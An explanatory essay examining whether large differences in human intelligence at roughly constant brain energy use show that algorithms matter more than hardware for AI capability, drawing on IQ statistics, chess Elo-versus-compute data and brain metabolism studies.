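# Differences in human intelligence at nearly constant brain energy use, and what they show about hardware and algorithms

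## What does the argument from human differences claim?

People differ widely in mental ability, although their brains differ little in size and energy use. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if one person can far outperform another on nearly the same biological hardware, then good organization and good methods must matter a great deal, and AI systems could become much more capable on the computers they already use. This conclusion is relevant to policy because one way for governments to slow AI would be to limit access to computer chips.

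The usual example is the mathematician John von Neumann. By the age of six he could divide eight-digit numbers in his head and converse in ancient Greek, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the biography *The Man From The Future*. He later founded game theory and supplied a substantial part of the technology behind the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Most adults cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yet an ordinary adult's brain and von Neumann's presumably ran on about the same power, which the University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* puts at 20 watts or less. The figure for von Neumann is inferred from what is normal in adults rather than measured.

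### The terms

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Psychologists summarize this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables behind many correlated scores. They usually find one dominant factor, which they call general intelligence, or *g*. It describes how scores correlate across a population and does not identify a part of the brain. Some people are exceptions to the pattern, such as savants, who can have an extraordinary memory or a gift for calculation, usually alongside low general ability.

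IQ is a test score that correlates strongly with *g*. Test makers scale it so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, is 15. A person with an IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the mean and outscores about 98 percent of people. Because the score only ranks people, an IQ of 140 does not mean that someone thinks twice as much or twice as well as someone with an IQ of 70.

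A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear prediction from the other captures. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, so brain size explains about 9 percent of the variance in IQ (0.3² = 0.09). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ only 4.5 points above the mean (0.3 × 15). Among people with brains of that size, IQ would still have a standard deviation of about 14.3 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. "Explained" here means only "predicted", because a third factor, such as good food in childhood, could enlarge the brain and raise IQ separately.

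Brain power, in the physical sense, is the energy the whole brain uses per second, measured in watts (joules per second). Two brains that each use 20 watts may do different amounts of processing, because power measures energy use rather than the number of operations. AI systems are more commonly measured by compute, the number of operations needed to produce a model (training) or to run it afterwards.

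### The argument in steps

1. Human abilities differ widely.
2. Brain power and brain size differ little.
3. So something else, such as organization or algorithms, accounts for most of the gap in ability.
4. So the capability of AI can rise greatly on fixed hardware.
5. So limits on hardware do not reliably limit capability.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about people that researchers can test by measurement. The remaining steps are inferences, and each can fail even if every step before it is true.

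The claim that abilities differ widely needs a point of comparison, and IQ cannot provide one because it only ranks people against one another. Yudkowsky himself, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), draws a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein sit close together, with the mouse and the chimpanzee not far below and a long empty stretch above. The research group AI Impacts disagrees, arguing in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is substantial relative to the space below it. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's scale can still say that people differ enormously in what they achieve, but small differences in ability might produce those large differences in achievement.

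Step 2 needs measurements of how much brain energy use varies between individuals. The figure of 20 watts is a rough value for adults in general, so it doesn't show whether people differ by 2 percent or by 40.

The inference to "something else" in step 3 is easiest to examine through *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), a beren.io blog essay that treats the contrast between ability and brain size as a puzzle. In machine learning, a model's loss *L* (a measure of its errors) tends to fall as a power law in *N*, the number of its parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). *L* is proportional to *N*^(−α), where α is a small positive number. If α were 0.1, doubling *N* would cut the loss by only about 7 percent. Human brains differ less than twofold in number of neurons. If brains follow a similar law, people should be nearly equal in ability, but they do not appear to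 be.

One solution is that something else causes the differences, as in step 3. But the essay also offers two solutions that would block the argument. The first is that many tasks may become solvable within a narrow band of loss around the human level, so a slight hardware advantage, such as a slightly larger brain, would let a person solve many more problems. The second is that the differences between people may be objectively tiny and only look large because test makers choose tasks on which people vary, leaving out the vast number that almost everyone can do and those that nobody can. The essay's author thinks the most likely answer combines the narrow band of loss with the effects of harmful mutations, plus a small contribution from the choice of tasks.

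The best-known objection to step 4, which moves from people to machines, comes from Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace was answering a related claim, that AI will pass quickly through the human range because all human brains are so alike. She grants that the brains are alike, but argues that the smartest people may have better copies of the same design rather than better designs. She compares this to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's repair to go very fast, because nearly all the design work is already done. Knowing this is little help to someone still trying to build a first car. If the differences between people come mostly from faults, they show how much faults can reduce intelligence, but not how hard it is to improve the design.

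More direct evidence for step 4 would come from computers. In Yudkowsky's chess example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed. This comparison doesn't involve human brains, and it covers only one game.

Step 5 also does not follow from step 4 alone. We can know that better algorithms are possible without knowing how soon anyone will find them, or how many experiments on large computers the search will take. A limit on hardware could therefore hold for long enough to matter, even if it eventually fails.

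### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the first part of the argument in his 2013 report, which asks whether a self-improving AI system would improve at an accelerating pace. He is wary of the correlation between brain size and IQ because childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites might explain both. He infers from it only that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size to be far more than twice as scientifically productive as average. He thinks it unlikely that small increases in brain size bring enormous returns, and more likely that "other factors" can greatly raise scientific productivity without a much larger brain.

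This is a cautious form of step 3. "Other factors" need not be algorithms, and scientific productivity depends on more than intelligence. Yudkowsky also thinks hardware matters. He holds that better algorithms increase the benefit of extra hardware and vice versa, and he suggests that such a feedback loop may have helped human ancestors' brains grow about fourfold over five million years.

The whole argument, including the part about limits on hardware, appears in *Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly*, Max H's May 2023 essay for the AI Worldviews Contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Max H argues that human-level thinking is not especially hard to create, since evolution produced it by blind trial and error in an organ that uses very little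 power. As further evidence, he cites differences between people. All modern humans, he writes, run on nearly the same hardware and have had nearly identical amounts of "training data" (the evolutionary history of the species and the experience of a single lifetime). Yet people differ greatly in ability, so he concludes that small changes to a mind's structure, algorithms or learning curriculum can make a large difference. He infers that similar changes could produce large gains in AI before anyone adds hardware. Partly for that reason, he expects that licensing and monitoring large training runs would not slow AI progress enough.

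This version also assumes that people receive about the same amount of experience, a premise that the five steps leave out and that needs evidence too. It lists curriculum among the causes of the gap, which is consistent with equal amounts of experience only if people differ a good deal in what they study and in what order.

A forum post, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, makes a similar argument about Albert Einstein. It argues that his brain did not need three times the training compute of an ordinary physics professor's. It attributes his advantage to small differences in "hyperparameters", the settings of a learning system that are fixed before it starts to learn, and concludes that forecasts of AI capability from compute alone are unlikely to work well. In the comments, one reader objected that Einstein's strength was creativity more than raw brainpower.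 Another pointed out that someone only slightly ahead of everyone else can make the discoveries at the frontier, so those discoveries give almost no evidence of how far ahead that person is in absolute terms.

### Four things that "not power" can mean

If something other than power accounts for most of the gap, more capable brains could have more parts, better parts, a better arrangement of parts, or better learned methods. Only the arrangement and the learned methods resemble algorithms. Extra neurons are more like extra chips, and more reliable neurons are like better chips, so if these explained the gap, the human case would be evidence for the importance of hardware.

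*Brain Efficiency*, a long forum post on the physical limits of computation, distinguishes four aspects of efficiency: the energy used per operation, the size of the circuit for a task, the amount of data needed to learn the task, and how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain could use close to the minimum energy physically possible for each operation and still use a poor method.

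*Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that two brains of equal volume can hold different numbers of neurons if one packs them more densely. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defend a related view about the species as a whole. They attribute what is special about human thought to a general, quantitative increase in the capacity to process information, and reject explanations based on special-purpose abilities. Their thesis compares humans with other animals, and it need not hold between one human and another.

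The forum post *how wide is human level intelligence* uses a toy calculation to show how much brain hardware would have to vary if it alone explained differences in intelligence. The calculation assumes an "effective neuron count" with a standard deviation of 76 percent of the average, far more than real neuron counts vary. Among ten billion people, the highest value should lie about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or roughly 5.9 times the average. The most intelligent person would then think as though they had about six times as many neurons as the median person. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs about 36 times the training compute for six times the parameters, though the author doubts that brains scale in the same way.

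*Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025), also on beren.io, describes the known biological correlates of IQ as low-level and general: brain volume, neuron count, and myelination, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibers. None of these is a special algorithm. Genes could raise intelligence by improving these parts. In an exchange on Econlib (2013), one participant noted that no one carries all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be much smarter than anyone on record.

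*Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggests that harmful variants might make neural signals noisier. This would impair long chains of reasoning more than quick recognition, because errors accumulate from step to step. For example, a hypothetical thinker who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete fifty steps without error in about 95 percent of attempts. If another thinker follows the same procedure with less reliable components and gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the figure drops to about 60 percent. Noise would also fit the finding that people with higher IQs react faster, since a brain with noisier signals has to gather them for longer before it can be sure of what it sees.

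One possible explanation is that some brains are wired better, so the same number of equally good neurons achieves more. This would be the closest biological counterpart to a better AI architecture. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* argues that it probably doesn't explain much. Large differences in architecture should show up in brain scans, and they would probably sort people into distinct types. IQ scores instead form a smooth bell curve, as expected when many small genetic effects add up. The paper leaves open the possibility that fine differences in connections, too small for scanners to detect, also make some brains more capable.

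*Better learned methods.* The forum post *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates competence, what a person can do now, from learning ability, how readily the person acquires new skills. Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who has played for several hours a day since he was five. The post argues that people differ hugely in competence but much less in learning ability, and it attributes most of the remaining differences in learning to "broken parts", much as Grace does. A learned method is the most obviously algorithmic of the four, since a person can acquire one with no change in brain size. It also takes practice, which for a machine means training compute. The Go champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, by the post's estimate, while the program AlphaGo needed about a hundred million to reach his level.

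## How large are the gaps in human ability?

IQ scores cannot be meaningfully compared as ratios because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If test makers had set the average at 500 instead of 100 and kept the same spread, people who now score 140 and 70 would score 540 and 470. The ratio between their scores would fall from 2 to about 1.15, although neither person had changed. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ with inches and grams, which start from a true zero.

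Differences in IQ points are also hard to interpret. Haier warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one way of diagnosing learning disabilities, treats the scores as ordinal at best, meaning they rank people without showing how far apart they are.

Unlike IQ, time, errors and output have a true zero, so they can be compared as ratios. Haier cites a proposal by the psychologist Arthur Jensen to replace IQ with response times in milliseconds on standard tasks. Someone who responds in 300 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who needs 600. But such a ratio describes only one task, and it depends on what one counts. A proofreader who catches 99 percent of misprints catches about 1 percent more than a colleague who catches 98 percent, but misses half as many.

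In contests, the natural measure is the win rate. Chess players use the Elo system, which turns results into ratings so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Elo chess ratings count a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, according to CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The scale's zero is as arbitrary as that of IQ, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But a gap in Elo points can be converted into odds and, for a computer program, roughly into compute.

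### Output at work and in science

In ordinary jobs, people's output differs by factors of two or three more often than by factors of a hundred. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, tested whether output varies more in jobs that demand more information processing. They corrected for measurement error, which exaggerates the spread, and for range restriction, which reduces it because employers have usually turned away the weakest applicants. The standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in moderately complex ones and 48 percent in highly complex ones. In a highly complex job, a worker one standard deviation above the average therefore produces about 2.8 times as much (1.48/0.52) as a worker one standard deviation below it. In a simple job the ratio is about 1.5.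 Output varies considerably more in sales jobs, which these figures exclude.

Ability is only one cause of these differences, since effort, experience and a good manager also raise output. The spread is larger in complex jobs, as we would expect if ability mattered more there, but experience may also matter more in those jobs.

Scientific output is much more uneven. It is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve, so a few people produce a large share of the total. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a research summary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, names science as the field with the clearest evidence that output is both heavy-tailed and partly predictable. It estimates that moving from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile of fit for such a career could multiply a person's expected output several times. On a bell curve, the 80th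 and 95th percentiles are only 0.8 standard deviations apart, so a modest difference in fit can go with a large difference in output.

Some of that unevenness comes from luck. A biologist who happens to study the right bacterium may get far more citations than an equally able colleague. For this reason, *How much does performance differ between people?* looks at "ex-ante" performance, the part one could have predicted. 80,000 Hours reports that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. This does not isolate ability, because early success also brings grants, students and better jobs, which lead to more success.

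The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, comes closer to separating these causes. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) compared contestants' scores with their later publications. Each extra point, out of 42, is associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations over a lifetime, according to a University of Bath article on the research, also titled *Invisible Geniuses*. If those percentages compound, a 20-point lead is associated with about 1.7 times the publications and 2.4 times the citations. Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with contestants who had narrowly missed a medal, and found no evidence that the medal itself helped. This is evidence against early recognition as the explanation, although high scorers may have had better training before the contest.

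Opportunity also had a large effect. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer publications and receive 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. From the relationship above, we would expect about the same gap in citations between contestants whose scores differed by 19 points, nearly half the exam's scale.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, the best-known long-term study of very high scorers, has followed more than 5,000 people and is planned to last 50 years. Many of them took the SAT, a college admission test, at about 13. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a finding that students from such talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the general rate. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World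 Problems* gives a much lower range of two to eight times the general rate for doctorates, publications, patents and university tenure. The samples probably differ in how selective they were.

A moderate difference in ability can produce a large difference in success, so neither figure means that these people have eight or fifty times the ability. Suppose two groups have the same bell-shaped spread of ability, with averages one standard deviation apart, and a career requires ability at least three standard deviations above the lower average. About 2.3 percent of the more able group would qualify, against 0.13 percent of the other, a 17-fold difference.

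More ability seems to help even near the top. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the "threshold hypothesis", which holds that extra ability stops adding to creativity beyond some level, and found little consistent evidence for it. Yet they cite a meta-analysis in which cognitive test scores correlate with creative achievement in science at only 0.19, explaining less than 4 percent of the variance. That figure is probably too low, since most of the underlying studies relied on people's reports of their own achievements, and the analysis left out gifted samples. Studies of high scorers may instead overstate the relationship, because being identified as gifted can lead to better teaching, which may explain some of the later success.

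### A chess gap converted into hardware

Chess is one of the few fields in which a gap in ability between two people can be expressed as a difference in compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 1,500 as the rating of an average player, which can stand in for a club player, and 2,882 as the highest human rating, which world champion Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

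(2,882 − 1,500) / 73 ≈ 19 doublings, and 2¹⁹ ≈ 524,000

At this rate, a program that plays like the club player needs about half a million times more compute to play like Carlsen. As odds, the same gap is 10^(1,382/400), or about 2,850 to 1. Both ratios are correct, because the size of the gap depends on how it is measured.

The answer also depends heavily on how many points each doubling of compute adds. Later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers, so Thompson and colleagues' figure may include some gains from the algorithms. The forum post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* avoids this problem by testing one old program, Stockfish 3, with eight times its usual compute. The program gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling, in fast games. When planning Deep Blue, IBM's engineers expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

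| Source of the rate | Elo points per doubling | Doublings from 1,500 to 2,882 | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, many programs | 73 | 19 | 500,000 times |
| Stockfish 3 with more compute | 63 | 22 | 4 million times |
| Deep Blue team's estimate | 60 | 23 | 8 million times |

A modern neural network can cover a similar gap with far less extra computation. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small one that chooses moves either directly or after searching through possible continuations. Without search it had a rating of 1,658, not far above the club player. With 1,000 searches per move, roughly a thousandfold increase in computation, or ten doublings, it reached 2,925, above Carlsen's peak. Gains then shrank to 189 points for the next tenfold increase and 137 for the one after that. The comparison with Carlsen is approximate because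 Braun's ratings come from matches against limited versions of Stockfish rather than against people. Still, the extra computation needed to cover the gap between two players is not fixed, since changing the program can reduce it from a factor of millions to about a thousand.

The calculation also does not describe what happens in the players' heads. Chess programs get stronger mainly by looking further ahead, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten options, looking four moves ahead would mean 10,000 positions and looking six ahead would mean a million. Strong human players consider very few of these. The factor of half a million is how much more computation a machine would need to make up the difference by searching, not how much more brain power Carlsen needs than a club player.

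The rate does not apply to other fields either. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute reduced the error of three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, which cannot be converted into Elo points. Physics and law have no agreed rating.

### Is the human range narrow or wide?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky puts the "village idiot" right beside Einstein on a scale of intelligence because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. He suggests that any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". When he showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

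Readers who discussed the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias found a likely reason for the disagreement. Anna Salamon distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is far larger than any gap between humans when measured by design effort, but this is much less obvious when measured by accomplishments such as technological invention. Another commenter suggested that Einstein and the village idiot are nearly equal in what people do without effort, such as learning a native language or guessing what others want, but far apart in deliberate reasoning.

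Yudkowsky granted that these were two different scales but doubted that they would differ so much. He was also wary of ranking minds by their achievements. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum while the other did physics, their achievements would be very different even though their minds were the same. The Olympiad contestants from poor countries are a milder, real example of this problem.

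If the range of human ability is narrow, AI should pass through it quickly. Scott Alexander discussed this prediction in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He wrote that, on Yudkowsky's view, an AI might reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Yet chess programs had taken about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Alexander found both the argument and the data convincing, and looked for a way to reconcile them.

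Alexander considered Katja Grace's reply that people may differ because of faults in their brains rather than better designs, but thought it left too much unexplained. He also suggested that human brains may be poorly suited to chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be very slow. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, with better players able to use more of the brain's computing power. But he noted that self-driving cars at the time also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, even though driving uses abilities that come naturally to people.

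Machines may not have a single level of skill. A self-driving car can have superhuman reflexes but handle ice badly, and its average skill may fall within the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average would fall in that range so often.

Alexander's last suggestion was that Yudkowsky's scale is wrong. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance between mouse and Einstein would then lie inside the human range, and steady progress would take a long time to cross that range. Alexander had no strong argument against this beyond a feeling that it could not be true. He also had no independent evidence for the numbers, which he chose to fit the puzzle.

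### How long AI took to cross it

AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to cross the range of human performance in several tasks. For chess, its estimate is 49 years, from 1957, when the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. AI Impacts warns that the sources for the early ratings are poor. Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 does not mark the end because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for that game, from some point before 1987 until 2017. Progress was much faster on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing the contents of photographs, where programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

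These times depend on both how fast the field moved and how far it had to go. The compute that chess programs used grew about a hundred-million-fold after 1957, so part of the 49 years was spent waiting for faster computers. Researchers also had to invent the methods. Braun's network started from random settings in 2026 and reached its superhuman level in two and a half days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It covered the whole human range in that time because other people had already worked out the methods.

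Language models crossed part of the human range in mathematics within a few years. In 2025, two systems built on them reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, less than a year after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparently the village idiot's level to apparently Einstein's. He added that this had so far taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is far longer than the one day in Alexander's example, but only about a tenth as long as chess took.

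## How much does brain energy use vary, and do higher scorers use more?

If the brains of more able people used more energy, we could learn little about brain organization from wide gaps in ability. The rough figure of 20 watts doesn't rule this out, so we need to know how much brain energy use varies between people and whether it varies with ability. Even large differences in energy use would explain none of the gaps if high and low scorers used the same amount on average.

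### Measuring the brain's power

The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, so its oxygen use is a good measure of how fast it uses energy. Researchers calculate oxygen use with the Fick principle, by multiplying the rate of blood flow through the brain by the amount of oxygen each unit of blood loses on the way.

oxygen use = blood flow × hemoglobin concentration × fall in oxygen saturation

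Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and saturation is the share of it carrying oxygen at a given moment.

Madsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of cerebral blood flow, oxygen metabolism, and lactate and N-acetyl-aspartate concentrations*, measured all of these in 26 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure blood flow in the arteries that supply the brain and oxygen saturation in a large vein that drains it. In a first group of ten people, an average of 57.5 milliliters of blood passed through each 100 grams of brain per minute. The blood contained an average of 9.1 millimoles of hemoglobin per liter, and its oxygen saturation fell by an average of 28.7 percentage points. Multiplying these averages gives about 150 micromoles of oxygen per 100 grams per minute. The ten individual results averaged 143, a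 slightly different figure because each person's values were multiplied before averaging.

Burning glucose releases about 468 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, so for a brain of 1,400 grams:

143.2 micromoles × 14 ≈ 2.0 millimoles of oxygen per minute

2.0 millimoles × 468 joules ≈ 938 joules per minute

938 / 60 ≈ 15.6 watts

The other 16 people averaged 156 micromoles, or about 17 watts. Using a different method, Duara, Grady and colleagues (1984) found in *Human Brain Glucose Utilization and Cognitive Function in Relation to Age* that the resting brains of 40 healthy men aged 21 to 83 used 4.6 to 4.7 milligrams of glucose per 100 grams of brain tissue per minute. That also comes to about 17 watts if the brain fully burns the glucose. The men's glucose use did not change significantly with age.

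### How much people differ

In the group of ten, the standard deviation was 32.6 micromoles, or 23 percent of the average. This spread combines differences in people's usual levels with daily fluctuations and measurement error. If it came only from usual levels, about two thirds of people would fall between 12 and 19 watts. Madsen and colleagues scanned everyone more than once, which makes it possible to separate the differences in usual levels from the rest.

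Two measurements taken about an hour apart in the same session agreed closely, with one predicting 89 percent of the variance in the other. Measurements from different sessions agreed much less. If each reading is a person's usual level plus a deviation on the day, and the deviations at two sessions are unrelated, then the readings correlate between sessions only because people's usual levels differ. The standard deviation of those usual levels is √(*r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂), where *r* is the correlation between the sessions and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations in each. The last column of the table gives this standard deviation as a share of the average.

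| Time between scans | People | Variance explained (*r*²) | Spread of usual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 10 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 1 day | 10 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 7 days | 10 | 0.56 | 21% |
| 4 to 7 weeks | 16 | 0.29 | 14% |

So lasting differences between people in brain energy use have a standard deviation of very roughly 14 to 21 percent, or 2 to 3 watts. The samples are too small for a more exact estimate. In one group, the raw spread among the same 16 people was 23 percent at the first scan and 16 percent at the second.

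The estimate could be too high or too low. An error that recurs at every scan of the same person, perhaps because of the shape of a vein, would look like a real difference between people. But the volunteers were young, healthy non-smokers who had fasted and avoided caffeine, so the whole population probably varies more. The figures are also per 100 grams of brain, and total power depends on brain size too. If brain weight had a standard deviation of 10 percent and were unrelated to metabolic rate, a spread of 14 percent per 100 grams would become about 17 percent for the whole brain.

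"Nearly constant" is therefore too strong. Someone one standard deviation above the average uses about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much energy per gram as someone one standard deviation below it. That is close to the ratio that Hunter and colleagues estimated for workers' output in simple jobs. The argument can still work with a weaker claim. Healthy adults' brains differ in power use by tens of percent, while a chess program needs hundreds of thousands of times more compute to get from a club player's level to Magnus Carlsen's.

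### The cost of thinking

Hard thinking adds little to the brain's total energy use. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the brain uses 5 percent more energy during goal-directed thought than at rest, or about 0.8 watts more for a brain that uses 15.6 watts.

The increase is small because a resting brain is still busy. In gray matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the connections between neurons, about 70 percent of the energy goes to signaling and the rest to keeping the cells alive and ready to fire. Signaling continues at rest because people still daydream, remember things and hear sounds, and their brains still regulate breathing and heartbeat. One researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) speculates that most of the brain's resting energy use goes toward predicting what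 the body will need next.

A task also shifts activity between brain regions. When someone turns from daydreaming to a puzzle, regions involved in solving it use more energy, while a set of regions called the default mode network uses less. According to the review *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), regional use of oxygen and glucose rarely changes by more than 25 percent, and the few studies that measured glucose use in the whole brain found anything from no significant increase to an increase of about 10 percent. The review also reports laboratory measurements in which professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a game than when sitting at rest, contrary to a popular claim that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Learning an entirely new skill seems to use more energy than most mental activity, but with practice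 the energy use can fall back to the resting level.

Effort therefore changes the brain's power use less than lasting differences between people do. Concentrating as hard as possible may add less than a watt, while two resting people can easily differ by three watts.

If a study comparing energy use with test scores finds that one group's brains use 20 or 30 percent more energy than another's during a test, the test is unlikely to be the whole reason. Much of the difference was probably there before the test began.

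### Do higher scorers' brains work less hard?

The neural efficiency hypothesis holds that more intelligent people's brains work less hard on the same task. If true, it would strongly support the argument from human differences, because more able brains would perform better while using less energy.

The hypothesis became prominent through a small experiment in 1988, which Haier, Siegel and Nuechterlein described in *Cortical glucose metabolic rate correlates of abstract reasoning and attention*. They used positron emission tomography (PET), in which researchers inject a radioactive relative of glucose that brain cells absorb but cannot fully break down. It builds up wherever cells are using a lot of glucose, and a scanner maps it. Eight young men solved Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Another 13 watched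 for targets on a screen, and nine looked at flashing images. Among the eight who took Raven's, those with higher scores tended to use less glucose. *Brain Size and Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate in Nonspecific Mental Retardation* (Haier, Chueh and colleagues, 1995) reports that the significant correlations in different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, ranged from −0.72 to −0.84.

With only eight people, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would have looked large. For an observed correlation of −0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.96. The correlations appeared all over the cortex and disappeared when the researchers divided each region's glucose use by the person's overall level. This suggests that the high scorers used less energy overall, which could have been true before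 the test began.

In 1992 Haier's group scanned people before and after they learned the computer game Tetris. Glucose use fell with learning, and it fell most in those with high IQs, as Haier and colleagues reported in 1995. Because each person was compared with themselves, lasting differences in metabolism cannot explain the change. But a second scan may be less stressful than the first, which could also lower energy use.

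During childhood the brain removes many of the connections between its neurons. Haier suggested that if this pruning fails, the surplus connections might waste energy and make thinking less effective, so he expected people with low IQs to have high glucose use. In the 1995 study, Haier and colleagues compared nine people with mild intellectual disability, seven with Down syndrome and ten controls while they watched for a zero among flashing digits. The first two groups used about 30 percent more glucose per 100 grams of cortex than the controls. The overall comparison just missed significance (*p* = 0.056), and the first two groups saw sharp digits, to make their task easier, while the controls saw blurred ones.

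A brain that uses more energy per gram does not necessarily use more in total, because it may also be smaller. The two groups with low IQs had brains about 80 percent as large as those of controls. A brain that uses 1.3 times as much energy per gram but weighs 0.8 times as much uses 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as much in total. This is a rough check, because the controls for brain size were different people and nearly all of them were men, who have larger brains on average.

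### What happens when the task is equally hard for everyone

In the 1988 experiment, everyone worked on the same problems, which were harder for the low scorers. The low scorers may have used more energy because they had to try harder. People with lower test scores also show more pupil dilation while they solve problems, which is presumably a result of effort rather than a cause of low intelligence.

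Larson, Haier and colleagues tested this explanation in *Evaluation of a "Mental Effort" Hypothesis for Correlations Between Cortical Metabolism* (1995) by matching the difficulty of a memory task to each person. They chose 14 men with an average IQ of about 123 and 14 with an average of about 104. Each man saw a string of digits, one per second, and then had to repeat it backwards. A computer adjusted the length of the strings so that each man got 90 percent right in an easy session and 75 percent in a hard one.

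In the easy session the two groups used almost the same amount of glucose. In the hard session the high scorers' use rose by about 6 percent and the average scorers' fell by about 7 percent, so the high scorers used about 17 percent more. The groups' responses to difficulty differed significantly (*p* = 0.013), but their overall glucose use did not (*p* = 0.07). So the relationship reversed, though less decisively than people sometimes suggest.

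Matching the difficulty to each person's ability meant that the high scorers did more work. In the hard session they handled strings of 7.0 digits on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. Giving everyone the same problems would instead make the low scorers try harder, so neither design directly measures how much energy a brain needs for a fixed amount of thinking. Larson and colleagues suggested that brighter people may be able to keep more information active at once, which would use more energy. They could not explain why the average scorers' energy use fell when the task became harder, although they thought a change of strategy was more likely than a loss of motivation.

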